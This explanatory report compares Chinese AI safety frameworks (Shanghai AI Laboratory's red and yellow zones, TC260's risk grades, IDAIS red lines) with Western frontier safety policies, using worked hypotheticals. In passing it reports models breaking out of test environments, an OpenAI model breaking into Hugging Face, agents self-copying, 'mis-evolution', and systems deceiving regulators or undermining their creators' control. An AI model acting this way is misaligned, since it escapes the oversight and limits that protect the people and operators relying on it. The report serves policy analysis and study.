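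The conclusion about red lines is better supported for hacking than for biology. A model that fails most hacking challenges is unlikely to manage a catastrophic attack. In biology, Chen and colleagues could not rule out that most models were already in the yellow zone, and they wrote that further claims would require "detailed threat modeling and in-depth assessment". They would need the same work to show how far the models were from the red line. It would have been more accurate to say that the biology tests found no evidence that any model had crossed it.

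### What the hacking test measured

The hacking results show how much a model's zone can depend on test details. Chen and colleagues used CyBench, a set of 40 professional-level challenges in which a model must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden string of text. Each model attempted each challenge once, with up to 30 messages and three chances to submit an answer.

| Model | Challenges solved, out of 40 | Success rate |
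|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10 | 25.0% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 9 | 22.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, without extended reasoning | 9 | 22.5% |
| Qwen-3-32B, with extended reasoning | 7 | 17.5% |
| Qwen-3-32B, without it | 2 | 5.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 | 0% |

One more solved challenge adds 2.5 percentage points, so DeepSeek-R1's lead means very little. The same Qwen model solved more than three times as many challenges with extended reasoning as without it, so a developer that tested only without it could seriously underestimate its model. The researchers may have underestimated Claude Sonnet 4 in this way, since they tested it only without extended reasoning.

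The models mostly solved challenges that the fastest human team had finished in under 11 minutes. The two exceptions had taken people 42 and 132 minutes. Of the 90 successful solutions, 83 came on the first submission, and models that started with a wrong answer rarely recovered. These were real limits in mid-2025, but a determined attacker would not stop after 30 messages. The results are also out of date, so a green result from 2025 is no evidence about a model such as OpenAI's Astra.

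Chen and colleagues also plotted each model's capability against its safety, as the AI-45° Law would suggest, and found that more capable models were less safe, which they call an "inherent trade-off". But they calculated safety in this test as 1 minus the success rate on CyBench, which gives DeepSeek-R1 a score of 0.75 and Llama-3.1-8B a score of 1. A model that gets better at hacking therefore scores as less safe, even if its developer adds excellent controls on who can use it, so the finding is nearly true by definition. It is a useful warning that models get better at hacking as their general capability improves, but it does not show that developers cannot make a capable model safe.

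A similar problem affects their suggestion that risk appears only above a critical level of capability. They report almost no hacking risk in models with a capability score below 0.4 and a clear rise above 0.8. The score is relative to the other models in the study, because the researchers rescaled every benchmark so that the worst model got 0 and the best got 1:

Rescaled score = (model's score − lowest score) ÷ (highest score − lowest score)

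On GPQA Diamond, the set of difficult science questions, scores ranged from 25.2 to 77.8 per cent. GPT-4o's score of 50.0 therefore became (50.0 − 25.2) ÷ (77.8 − 25.2) ≈ 0.47. If the study had included a model with a perfect score, GPT-4o's rescaled score would have been about 0.33 without any change in GPT-4o itself. The pattern may be real, but a developer could not use 0.4 as a fixed threshold for future models.

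### The February 2026 update

Version 1.5 of the tests covers five areas instead of seven. Researchers at Shanghai AI Laboratory used more complex scenarios for cyber offence and measured how well newly released models could persuade other models. In the tests of uncontrolled AI research, they shifted their focus from hidden goals to what they call "mis-evolution", in which an agent becomes less safe as it adds to its own memory and tools. This is closer to how people now use AI. An agent that works for weeks may come to behave differently from the model the developer tested before release.

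The update also focuses more on remedies, which worked better against persuasion than against agents that become unsafe as they work. A yellow result is more useful when it comes with a remedy developers can try.

The update does not cover biological and chemical risks or collusion. The omission of biology is serious because the 2025 tests had left the most doubt there, and the update does not show whether the models of early 2026 were yellow or red for biological weapons. AI45Lab calls version 1.5 an "incremental update" and still lists all seven areas on its website, so it has not necessarily abandoned the two missing ones.

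### The thresholds side by side

The table compares version 2.0 of the Shanghai framework with the three Western policies.

| | Shanghai framework | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main risk areas | Cyber offence, biological, chemical, large-scale persuasion, loss of control | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI, automated AI research | Biological and chemical, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; manipulation; automated AI research; evading human control |
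| Kind of limit | Qualitative, with benchmarks as evidence | Mostly qualitative | Qualitative | Qualitative |
| With or without safeguards | Defines capability without them; the 2025 tests used models as released | Tests capability without refusals and assesses safeguards separately | Tests capability without refusals and assesses safeguards separately | Defines capability without them and assesses safeguards separately |
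| Required response | Yellow: stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. Red: suspend development, deployment or both | Stated safeguards; a duty to delay in two limited situations | High: no release without sufficient safeguards. Critical: safeguards during development too | Stronger security, and a case that the risk is acceptable before release |
| Who decides | Whichever developer adopts it | Company leadership; the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust approve some reports | Company leadership, on the advice of an internal safety group | Internal governance bodies |

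The choice of risk areas matters most for persuasion. OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks covered by its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. Three months later, Chen and colleagues put most of the models they tested in the yellow zone for it. That finding would have required a developer following the Shanghai framework to strengthen its safeguards and control deployment, but it would have required no action under OpenAI's framework. Google DeepMind added manipulation to its policy that September, so this is not simply a difference between China and the West.

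The yellow results also had little practical effect. All 18 models were already available to the public, and nobody could recall the 13 open-weight ones. Chen and colleagues were outside researchers, so they could publish a model's zone but not impose the restrictions that were supposed to follow.

A model's test result can depend on whether testers remove its safeguards. A model that knows how to make a weapon but refuses to explain it looks safe in a test of the released version. Western developers can test special versions of their own models that rarely refuse. Chen and colleagues used the proprietary models through the developers' ordinary services, so a refusal could hide an ability. The 2025 biology tests measured refusals as well as knowledge, which partly addresses the problem. For open-weight models, Tse and colleagues now recommend a stricter method, in which testers try to find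 the most a well-resourced attacker could get from the model by modifying it.

Numerical thresholds would be easier to check, but few developers rely on them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* identifies xAI and Magic as the exceptions that put heavy emphasis on benchmark scores. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) credits xAI for its numerical thresholds but finds that the company covers few risks and does not explain which safeguards follow when a model exceeds one. The index describes Meta's thresholds as the only outcome-based ones among the company policies it reviewed, which makes them the closest to Shanghai's red lines. But it considers Meta's threshold for acting too high and finds the company unclear about who makes the decision. Besides a measurable limit, a developer needs a response and someone responsible for carrying it out.

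### A model that helps novices make a biological weapon

Suppose a developer asks 200 people with undergraduate science degrees to plan the production of a known biological weapon. Half have only a search engine, and the other half also have a new model without its usual refusals. Experts judge 10 of the first group's 100 plans workable, and 30 of the second group's. The model cannot design a new pathogen or run a laboratory by itself. The developer plans to offer the model only through its own servers, where filters stop 99 per cent of dangerous requests.

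Anthropic would probably conclude that the model had crossed its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons, because the model significantly helps people who have basic technical training. The company could release the model once the safeguards its policy requires were in place. If the company could not keep those safeguards as strong as they are now, it would break a promise, but it would not clearly have to pause.

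Under OpenAI's framework, the model would reach the High level, which covers models that could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. OpenAI could continue to develop it but could not release it until safeguards had sufficiently reduced the risk. The Critical level, which requires safeguards during development as well, would apply if the model could help an expert create a highly dangerous new kind of threat, or could carry out the whole process without human involvement.

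Google DeepMind asks a slightly different question: whether the help would add to the expected harm on a severe scale. The rise from 10 workable plans to 30 would not be enough to answer it, because the company would also have to estimate how many people would try to build a weapon, how many of those with a workable plan would succeed, and how much damage they would do. If it concluded that the model had reached the critical level, it would have to argue, before releasing the model, that its safeguards made the remaining risk acceptable.

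The result under the Shanghai framework depends on how one interprets the red line. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes the first version's red line for biology as "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents". The model clearly does this when its refusals are turned off. On a literal reading, it therefore crosses the red line, and the developer must suspend development, deployment or both. This would be stricter than any of the three Western policies.

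On a more lenient reading, a model's zone depends on the whole situation. Identity checks and filters change the deployment environment and make it harder for malicious novices to use the model, which could put it in the yellow zone. The developer could then release it under controls, much as it could under OpenAI's High level. This reading is probably closer to the framework's intended meaning, because a suspension lasts only until the developer has adequately reduced the risk. But only the stricter reading requires a pause in development, so a developer under commercial pressure has a strong incentive to choose the lenient one.

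*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* reports that the framework prescribes two benchmarks, WMDP-Bio, which tests hazardous knowledge, and LAB-Bench, which tests skills used in biological research. A high score on either is a good reason to investigate further, but it does not show how much the model would help someone who can already search the internet. The imagined experiment measures this directly.

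The answer changes if the developer intends to publish the model's weights, because filters on the developer's servers would then offer no protection and an attacker could train away the refusals. Tse and colleagues therefore want lower capability thresholds for open-weight models. They would suspend the release of a red model and allow only a restricted or gradual release of a yellow one. Even a yellow rating would be hard to justify for the hypothetical model, because it was acceptable only with filters that would no longer be in place.

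The developer might also argue that a rival's model already offers the same help. All four approaches give this argument some weight. Anthropic and OpenAI can take competitors' behaviour into account, within the limits of their policies, and Google DeepMind considers additional harm. Tse and colleagues recommend comparing a new open-weight model with existing tools, since a model adds little risk if the help it offers is already cheap and accessible elsewhere. They also acknowledge that this comparison can miss small increases in risk that add up to a large one. If each new model is only slightly more helpful to a would-be attacker than the last, every release can look acceptable while novices gradually become able to make the weapon.

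### How much risk is tolerable

A capability threshold identifies a dangerous model but does not determine how much risk is acceptable after the developer has added safeguards. Suppose, for example, that five people a year would seriously attempt an attack. Each would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding without the model, and a 1 in 200 chance with the model and its safeguards. The expected number of successful attacks would rise from 0.005 a year (5 × 1/1,000) to 0.025 a year (5 × 1/200), or from one every 200 years to one every 40.

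These figures are invented, and a real developer would struggle to estimate them. But even a developer that knew them exactly could not tell from any of the four documents whether one attack every 40 years was acceptable. It would have to decide whether the safeguards "sufficiently" reduced the risk, or whether the remaining risk was "tolerable". People can agree on such words while having very different levels of danger in mind.

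This is a general weakness of the Western policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored company frameworks against 65 criteria, and every company got less than 25 per cent for defining how much risk it would tolerate. It also found that companies word their thresholds subjectively. If a company does not clearly define how much risk it will tolerate, outsiders cannot check whether it has stayed within its own limits. Its products may still be safe, because a company can have strong safeguards without stating what level of risk they should achieve.

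Like the Western policies, the Shanghai framework does not define a clear stopping point. AI45Lab describes scales for the severity and likelihood of harm, which are necessary for setting a limit. But a scale from "unlikely" to "likely" still needs a point at which the developer must stop, and Tse and colleagues leave this to overall judgement. The coloured zones look more precise than the Western wording, but a developer has to make much the same judgement to choose between yellow and red.

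Even a rough probability would give critics much more to dispute than the word "sufficient" does, because the developer would have to reveal its assumptions, such as the number of expected attackers or the reliability of the filters. There are still reasons to be cautious about demanding numbers. Aviation regulators can set accident rates because they have records of millions of flights, but nobody has comparable records of catastrophes caused by AI. A developer could also produce a very small probability by making optimistic assumptions.

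### Whether the framework binds any developer

The Shanghai framework does not bind developers by itself. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* describes it as an exemplar for developers and others to adopt. Shanghai AI Laboratory could follow it when building its own models, but the framework sets no penalty for ignoring a red line.

Western policies are also largely promises that companies make to themselves, and the companies can rewrite them, as Anthropic did. But a company's policy comes from the people who control the model. When OpenAI designated Astra as Critical, its rules required stronger safeguards, and its managers had the authority to put them in place. If Chen and colleagues classified a DeepSeek model as red, DeepSeek could keep offering it without breaking a promise, unless it had adopted the framework.

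Z.AI's involvement in the companion therefore matters because the company releases frontier models. Tse and colleagues cite its GLM-5.3, which security partners tested in controlled settings before Z.AI widened access and eventually published the weights. This staged release is better evidence of changed behaviour than a framework alone, though Z.AI co-wrote the document that cites it as an example and judged for itself when the model was ready. The Future of Life Institute had found in December 2025 that Z.AI was sharing more about how it assessed risks, but that companies' disclosures, including Z.AI's, still fell short.

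No developer is known to have suspended a model because it crossed one of the Shanghai red lines, so the strictest part of the framework has not yet been tested in practice. A test may be approaching, since Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported in August 2026 that risk indices on its monitoring platform had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. Concordia AI can publish such a warning, but the developer or a regulator decides whether to restrict a model.

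## Risk grades in the national AI Safety Governance Framework

Unlike Shanghai AI Laboratory, TC260 grades risks in its AI Safety Governance Framework by where people use an AI application, how intelligent it is and how widely people use it. A hospital's diagnostic program and a shop's chatbot can therefore receive different grades even if both run on the same model.

### Three versions in three years

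TC260 has issued a new version every September, during China's national cybersecurity week.

| Version | Released | Risk classes | Grading | Other main changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 9 September 2024 | Inherent and application | The idea of grading AI systems | First national list of risks and countermeasures |
| 2.0 | 15 September 2025 | Adds derivative risks | Three criteria and five levels | Advice for each stage of an AI system's life |
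| 3.0 | 14 September 2026 | The same three | The same criteria, with more emphasis on matching measures to the grade | Separate treatment of agents and robots; an appendix on agents |

TC260 wrote the first version of the framework to carry out the Global AI Governance Initiative and build consensus on AI safety, according to *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* calls that version a "declaration" and its successor an "instruction manual". The second version has more than 30 measures, arranged by stage of development and use. For example, developers should be able to return to an earlier version of a model during research, and they should check outside tools for vulnerabilities before deployment. Once a system is running,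 its operators should keep logs.

Accounts differ on when derivative risks became a separate class. According to Geopolitechs, the first version already had all three classes. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* describes only two in that version, with ethical and cognitive problems included among the risks of using AI, and says the second version introduced derivative risks. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, gave the same account as SESEC in a state television interview, which appears in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). The difference matters little in practice, because the first version already discussed some of these social effects.

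The third version responds to the spread of AI agents. TC260 writes in the preface that AI is moving from "answering questions" to "performing tasks", which is spreading dangers from cyberspace into the physical world. CNCERT, the national cybersecurity emergency team, organised the work on the second version. For the third, TC260 instead brought in the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, the CAC's data and technology centre, and other institutes and companies, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

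### Inherent, application and derivative risks

Inherent risks come from weaknesses in the technology itself, including its models, algorithms, data and computing equipment. In data poisoning, for instance, an attacker alters the documents a model uses, so the model gives wrong answers even though its software works as designed.

Application risks arise from mistakes or abuse when people use AI. One of TC260's examples is embodied AI, which controls a physical machine. A surgical robot could injure a patient if its sensors misread what is in front of it.

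Derivative risks are AI's wider effects on society, the environment, culture and ethics. Geopolitechs mentions lost jobs, data centres' electricity use and students who lose their creativity by relying on AI too much. TC260 also includes the possibility of AI escaping human control in this class.

The classes describe where a risk comes from, and one incident can belong to all three, as when an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face. TC260 treats a model breaking rules and bypassing safeguards as an inherent risk, an agent launching a cyberattack on its own initiative as an application risk, and AI escaping human control as a derivative risk. The classes help people decide where to look for a remedy, but they don't show how serious a risk is. The framework also grades risks so that regulators know which are most urgent.

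### Export controls as a supply-chain risk

The most unusual inherent risk in TC260's framework is the loss of supplies through foreign export controls, which is listed next to backdoors in chips and faulty software components.

There is a reasonable argument for calling this an *anquan* risk. Information security has long included availability, because a system that stops working when people need it can harm them, as can one that leaks their data. A hospital that could no longer get software updates might have to run a diagnostic program with a known flaw, or do without the program.

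Calling the risk inherent is harder to justify, because TC260 defines inherent risks as technical defects or weaknesses, and an export ban is a government decision.

TC260's list of risks includes a loss of supplies, such as when an export ban stops a developer from buying chips. The three main Western scaling policies, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, cover only harm that a model could cause or help someone cause. An export ban might delay those risks, because a developer that could not buy chips could take longer to reach one of the policies' thresholds.

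### How the grades work

TC260 introduced three grading criteria in the second version and kept them in the third:

- **Application setting:** where and for what purpose people use the system. An error in an intensive care unit usually matters more than one in a video game.
- **Level of intelligence:** how capable the system is and how much it can do without a person.
- **Scale of use:** how many people, organisations or other systems depend on it.

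Scale can make an application more dangerous without changing the software or its score on an accuracy test. Suppose a hospital uses an AI assistant to decide which patients need attention first. Ten patients a day need urgent care, and the assistant wrongly classifies 1 per cent of them as routine, which delays care for about 37 patients a year. If 300 similar hospitals use the assistant, it delays care for about 11,000 patients a year.

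SESEC translates the five levels as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious risk. The first appendix of the third version covers the principles for assigning them. According to 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a state media report, the new version puts more emphasis than earlier versions on grading risks and matching the response to the grade. Wen describes this as a "dynamic balance", in which safeguards become stricter or looser with the level of risk. This makes the official formula of development and security more practical, since officials can demand more from a dangerous application without slowing down every other use of AI.

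TC260 has since turned the idea into a draft national standard on grading AI applications, released for comment on 15 July 2026. According to China Briefing, a business advisory publication, a company first identifies risks by looking at the application's setting, its task, and its capability and autonomy. Tasks include generating content, supporting a decision and controlling something autonomously. The company then estimates how likely each risk is and how much harm it would cause, and the whole application receives the strictest grade that applies. Scale is no longer one of the three headings, although it presumably still affects the estimate of harm.

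Using the strictest grade prevents one disastrous fault from being hidden, as it could be in an average safety score. But the draft is meant for developers and operators to grade their own applications, and they have a commercial reason to choose lower estimates. China Briefing advises companies to learn the grading logic early so they can design products for a "target tier". That could make products safer if, for instance, a company adds human supervision to earn a lower grade. It could also encourage a company to describe one large service as several small ones.

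### Why agents are hard to grade

An agent is harder to grade than a chatbot because its uses are less predictable. Its owner may install it to arrange meetings and later let it pay bills, which changes the setting and the possible harm. China Briefing says that companies will need to reassess their applications over time. For agents, this might mean reassessing whenever the owner grants an important permission.

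TC260's second appendix is a risk management framework for agents. At nine pages in Chinese, it is three times as long as the appendix on grading. In the main text, TC260 distinguishes four kinds of agent risk:

| Risk | What can go wrong | Example for an agent that manages hospital appointments |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and permissions | The agent has too much access, or someone steals its credentials | It can open medical records that it does not need |
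| Reasoning and planning | It misunderstands the goal, or someone diverts it to another | Told to shorten the waiting list, it cancels appointments |
| Use of tools | Someone tampers with a tool or with the data the tool returns | A false calendar makes it book patients on a day when the clinic is closed |
| Memory | It remembers false information or exposes what it has stored | It tells one patient about another patient's treatment |

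These are mostly problems of access and engineering, which operators can reduce without changing the model. For example, the hospital could let the agent propose cancellations but require staff to approve them.

The appendix is part of a larger effort to govern agents. In May 2026, the CAC, the National Development and Reform Commission and MIIT jointly issued guidance on agents. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* says this was the first time the government had systematically treated agents as infrastructure and a subject of governance in their own right, rather than as another application of language models. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes a 90-page report from a major standards body that identifies 11 threats from agents and proposes eight new standards. The newsletter interprets the report as a move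 from ad hoc warnings, like those about OpenClaw, towards more systematic governance.

### Grading a hospital triage assistant

Triage is the sorting of patients by how urgently they need care. The imaginary assistant above is used in 300 hospitals, where it recommends an order of treatment that nurses can change. The draft standard lists risks in five domains. The illustrative grades below show how an assessor might rate the assistant, on a scale from 1 (low) to 5 (extremely serious).

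| Domain | Main concern | Possible grade |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber systems | An attacker uses the assistant to enter a hospital's network | 2, moderate |
| Information | Medical records leak | 3, considerable |
| Physical world | Patients in danger wait too long | 4, major |
| Cognition and derivative risks | Nurses stop relying on their own judgement | 2, moderate |
| Ethics | The assistant is less accurate for some groups of patients | 3, considerable |

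The average is 2.8, which would round to "considerable". Under the rule that the strictest grade applies, the assistant is a major risk because of the harm it could do to patients. The hospitals could require nurses to confirm every recommendation. If the nurses caught nine errors in ten, the number of urgent patients who wait too long would fall from about 11,000 a year to 1,100. The assessor would have to judge whether this justifies a lower grade, but the decision would rest on harm to patients, as it should.

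Grading by use suits this case because the danger comes from the setting and the scale. Both are fairly easy to establish, since hospitals know where they use the assistant and how many patients it assesses. The Carnegie Endowment describes the grades in the framework's second version as a rubric that sector regulators can apply. A health regulator would know much more than a model developer about which delays are dangerous. In July 2026, TC260 also invited participants to draft separate safety documents for AI in healthcare, finance and broadcasting.

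The assistant would cross none of the capability thresholds set by Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, because it cannot help someone build a weapon, break into a well-protected network or automate AI research. The companies deliberately limit their policies to catastrophes and leave ordinary medical errors to other rules. But a government that relied on such policies alone would have no response to a product that delayed care for thousands of patients.

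### Grading an unreleased model that can hack

Suppose a developer has just trained a model that can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and exploit them without human help. Forty engineers are testing it on an internal network. The company has not decided whether to release it, and none of its products use it.

| Criterion | What an assessor would find |
|---|---|
| Application setting | A company's internal tests |
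| Level of intelligence | Very high |
| Scale of use | Forty people |

Two of the three criteria suggest a modest risk. The company might argue that there is nothing to grade yet, because the draft standard covers AI applications and this model has no application. But anyone who stole the model's parameters could start using it to attack networks within hours. The model could also cause harm during the tests, as an OpenAI model did when it broke into Hugging Face.

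TC260 warns that AI lets people carry out complex attacks by giving instructions in ordinary language, and that defences based on fixed rules may fail. It also reports that advanced models have repeatedly completed multi-step attack simulations on their own and broken out of their test environments. A defender of the grades could therefore argue that an assessor should consider what the model might do if it escaped, and give it the highest grade because the strictest one applies.

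That would be the right result, but the assessor could reach it only by measuring the model's hacking ability. The criterion of intelligence is too general to show this, because two models could be equally capable and autonomous overall even if one is excellent at hacking and the other at designing bridges. The assessor would need hacking tests and a rule about which results are too dangerous, which together amount to a capability threshold.

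OpenAI's Critical level for cyberattacks already provides such a rule, and it applies during development. The company still has to test the model early and interpret the results honestly. But the rule would require safeguards while only 40 people were using the model, whereas a grade based on use may stay low until the model is released to the public.

China could combine the two methods by grading applications and requiring tests of the most capable models before deployment. This would be better than stretching the application criteria to cover models that have no application.

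### The European Union's tiers

The EU's AI Act (2024) is the closest Western counterpart to TC260's grades. *Risk levels*, an explanation by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, says the Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, the same two factors TC260 uses in its draft standard. Most applications, such as spam filters and customer service chatbots, face few or no rules, and duties become stricter as the risk rises.

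The triage assistant would be fairly easy to classify in Europe because the Act lists emergency patient triage as a high-risk use. The developer would not have to weigh five domains, but the list also takes less account of scale, so the assistant would normally be high-risk whether it was used in one hospital or 300. The Act also sets separate duties for the most capable general-purpose models, whatever their use. The EU has therefore accepted that use-based tiers are not enough by themselves. However, these duties mainly concern models that companies place on the European market, so they may not cover the hacking model, which is still unreleased.

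The Act is law and TC260's framework is not, but for now the difference matters less. *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the EU decided in July 2026 to postpone its deadlines for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Until then, neither the European high-risk duties nor a Chinese risk grade would bind the makers of the triage assistant, though other medical and data laws might.

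### What an advisory framework does in practice

Developers have reasons to follow the framework even though it isn't legally binding. Wen calls it a ruler that regulators can use to measure companies, and he thinks following it can also earn customers' trust. Suppose the triage assistant leaks patients' records and a regulator investigates whether the company protected them properly. The legal duty comes from China's data protection law, but the regulator may compare the company's precautions with TC260's advice.

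China Briefing notes that regulators frequently use voluntary national standards in the same way. State-owned companies may also require suppliers to meet a standard before any law does. Under the binding laws, a company that mishandles personal information can be fined up to 50 million yuan (about US$7 million) or 5 per cent of the previous year's turnover.

The framework also gives companies early notice of future standards. TC260 mentioned grading in 2024, set out the criteria and levels in 2025 and published the draft standard in 2026. A company that read the second version had about ten months to prepare for the draft. Geopolitechs sees the annual updates as a way for the CAC to keep its influence without rushing to issue new binding rules.

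China Briefing suggests that regulators might eventually impose stricter filing, assessment or licensing requirements on applications with high grades. At present, though, a "major" grade does not by itself oblige a company to delay a product.

### Standards and laws announced in November 2026

In early November 2026, the Chinese government said it was preparing safety standards that cover AI systems from development to deployment. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), an automated digest of reports from Bloomberg and others, attributes the announcement to China's economic planning agency. The government also plans to pass laws on data, computing power and algorithms, regulate important AI applications, and issue ethical guidance. It intends to monitor AI's effect on jobs, protect workers who lose their jobs, and review the rules regularly. The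 rules would probably affect companies including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

Development-stage standards could close the gap that the hacking model exposes if they required developers to test for dangerous abilities before deployment. The reports give no text or timetable for the standards, so it is too early to know whether the standards will contain capability thresholds or be mandatory.

The State Administration for Market Regulation, which oversees standards, announced on 24 November that China had led the development of 78 international AI standards. Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026) divides them into 29 general standards, covering subjects such as data governance and trustworthiness, and 49 for particular sectors, such as smart cities and manufacturing. The total shows how active China has become in standards bodies, but it is weak evidence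 about frontier safety because almost two-thirds of the standards are sector-specific.

The administration also said that China and several other countries had jointly developed a guideline on the risks of generative AI, including deepfakes and model poisoning. It called the guideline the first proposal for an international standard on governing generative AI. Both examples fit TC260's approach, which covers the reliability and misuse of AI applications as well as more extreme dangers.

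It is less clear when China will pass a comprehensive AI law. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* says that the national legislature included AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026 but has not published an official draft. China Briefing says that China dropped a comprehensive law from its 2025 agenda in favour of pilots, standards and narrower rules. Both accounts can be true if the work plans refer to AI legislation in general rather than to a single law.

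Legal scholars have published several draft AI laws. One, led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, proposes a dedicated AI regulator, special duties for foundation models (general models on which others build applications) and licences for high-risk AI activities. Another, from the China University of Political Science and Law, would regulate AI by risk, with stronger controls on advanced systems. Either draft could give TC260's grades legal consequences. The special duties and stronger controls could also apply to a dangerous model before it has any users, but no official bill yet contains them.

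## Red lines: threshold, prohibition and bottom line

TC260's risk grades make requirements stricter in steps, while a red line is supposed to mark something that must not happen at all. In practice, the term covers both conditional limits and outright bans. It also overlaps with a third idea in Chinese official language, the "bottom line" (底线).

### Three meanings

In the Shanghai framework, a red line is a threshold. A developer that crosses it may continue once it has reduced the risk, as with OpenAI's Critical level.

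In international statements, "red line" means a prohibition. The campaign *Global Call for AI Red Lines* defines red lines as bans on behaviours or uses "deemed too dangerous to permit under any circumstances", so better safeguards would not make them acceptable.

A bottom line is a minimum that officials must hold while they pursue other aims. It can be an exact number, such as China's farmland "red line" of 1.8 billion mu (120 million hectares), which surveyors can check. The bottom line for AI has no such number, and Chinese officials usually describe it as an outcome to avoid. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection by the American research institute MIRI, includes a statement urging countries to ensure that "risks beyond human control do not occur" and that people can always "press the stop button at critical moments". Officials can learn from this what they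 must preserve, but a developer could not use it to decide which model to stop.

| | Threshold | Prohibition | Bottom line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who uses it | Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI; Western developers under other names | International groups of scientists and campaigners; the EU in its AI Act | TC260 and Chinese officials |
| What counts as crossing it | The developer judges, partly from tests, that the risk is intolerable | Someone or something does what the rule forbids or, in some versions, an AI system becomes able to do it | Officials judge that a risk threatens people's rights, the public interest, national security or human survival |
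| What follows | Suspension until the developer has reduced the risk | Under the EU's law, fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover; under the scientists' statements, nothing automatic | Officials should act promptly, but there is no fixed measure |

Suppose a company finds that its new agent can copy itself to other computers. If the red line were a threshold, the company could stop, add controls and resume once the risk was tolerable. If it were a prohibition on self-copying, the agent would be ruled out however good the controls were. If it were a bottom line, an official would have to decide whether the agent threatened the public, and might allow it on a closed network.

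The *Global Call* mixes the first two meanings. It defines red lines as absolute but cites the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as early examples, and those policies let a developer proceed when its safeguards are good enough. Supporters of a permanent ban and supporters of conditional pauses could therefore both sign the call, which makes signatures easier to collect but a treaty harder to draft.

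### The five red lines agreed in Beijing

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) produced the best-known list of prohibitions. Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University founded this series of meetings with two Western computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and the first was held in England in October 2023. The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from the second meeting in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, lists five prohibitions.

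| Red line | What it rules out | What is hard to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | A system that can copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance, or build others at least as able | Whether the line still holds if people approve but do not help |
| Power seeking | Actions that unduly increase a system's own power and influence | How much is "unduly" |
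| Assisting weapon development | Substantially helping people to design weapons of mass destruction, or violating the biological or chemical weapons conventions | How much help is "substantial", and compared with what |
| Cyberattacks | A system that can carry out attacks on its own that cause serious financial loss or similar harm | How large a loss is "serious" |
| Deception | A system that can consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other four lines | How anyone would detect deception that succeeds |

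Three of the five lines limit what a system is able to do, whereas the line on power seeking limits what it does. OpenAI's Astra, for example, probably crosses the cyberattack line through its hacking ability alone, so the Beijing statement, taken literally, would have forbidden a model that OpenAI's rules allow under controls.

The statement has 24 signatories. The Chinese signatories include Yao, Zhang, Xue Lan, Fu Ying, Zeng Yi, three leaders of BAAI, the chief executive of Zhipu AI and the head of research at ByteDance. The others include Bengio, Russell and Geoffrey Hinton. Bengio, Hinton and Yao have all won the Turing Award. Nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Shanghai AI Laboratory signed. The signatures do not commit the companies or the governments that the signatories advise.

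The scientists also proposed ways to keep AI systems from crossing the lines. Governments would register models and training runs above certain levels of computing power or capability. Countries would have to meet global safety standards to enter world markets, and developers would have to show convincingly that their systems would not cross a line. Developers and public funders would spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

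On the second day, the scientists presented the list to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), an account by FAR.AI, the research organisation that organised the event. The organisers' impression of a meeting is weak evidence about policy.

### What the later meetings added

A developer that has promised never to cross a red line needs to know when it is getting close. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), from the group's Venice meeting that September, proposes early-warning thresholds, which are levels of capability suggesting that a model might cross a red line or come near it. Models below these thresholds would need only limited testing. For a more capable model, the developer would have to make a "safety case", a quantitative argument strong enough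 to convince other scientists. Governments could require independent experts to approve the safety case before any further training or release.

The Venice statement therefore set a threshold before each prohibition. The signatories also asked governments to agree on incident reporting and contingency plans, so that they would be ready if a model crossed a red line anyway. Two of the signatories, Yang Chao and Lu Chaochao of Shanghai AI Laboratory, later co-wrote the December 2024 paper on the AI-45° Law, in which the yellow line serves the same purpose as the Venice thresholds.

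The Shanghai meeting in July 2025 called for "verifiable" global red lines on AI's behaviour and for an international body to coordinate standards and checks. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) notes that earlier statements mostly placed the dangers in the future, while the Shanghai statement says some current systems already show both the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' control.

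Moving red lines from abilities to behaviour avoids prohibiting a useful model for what it might do, but a regulator may learn of a violation only after the harm has occurred. Early-warning thresholds would still be necessary to prevent that harm.

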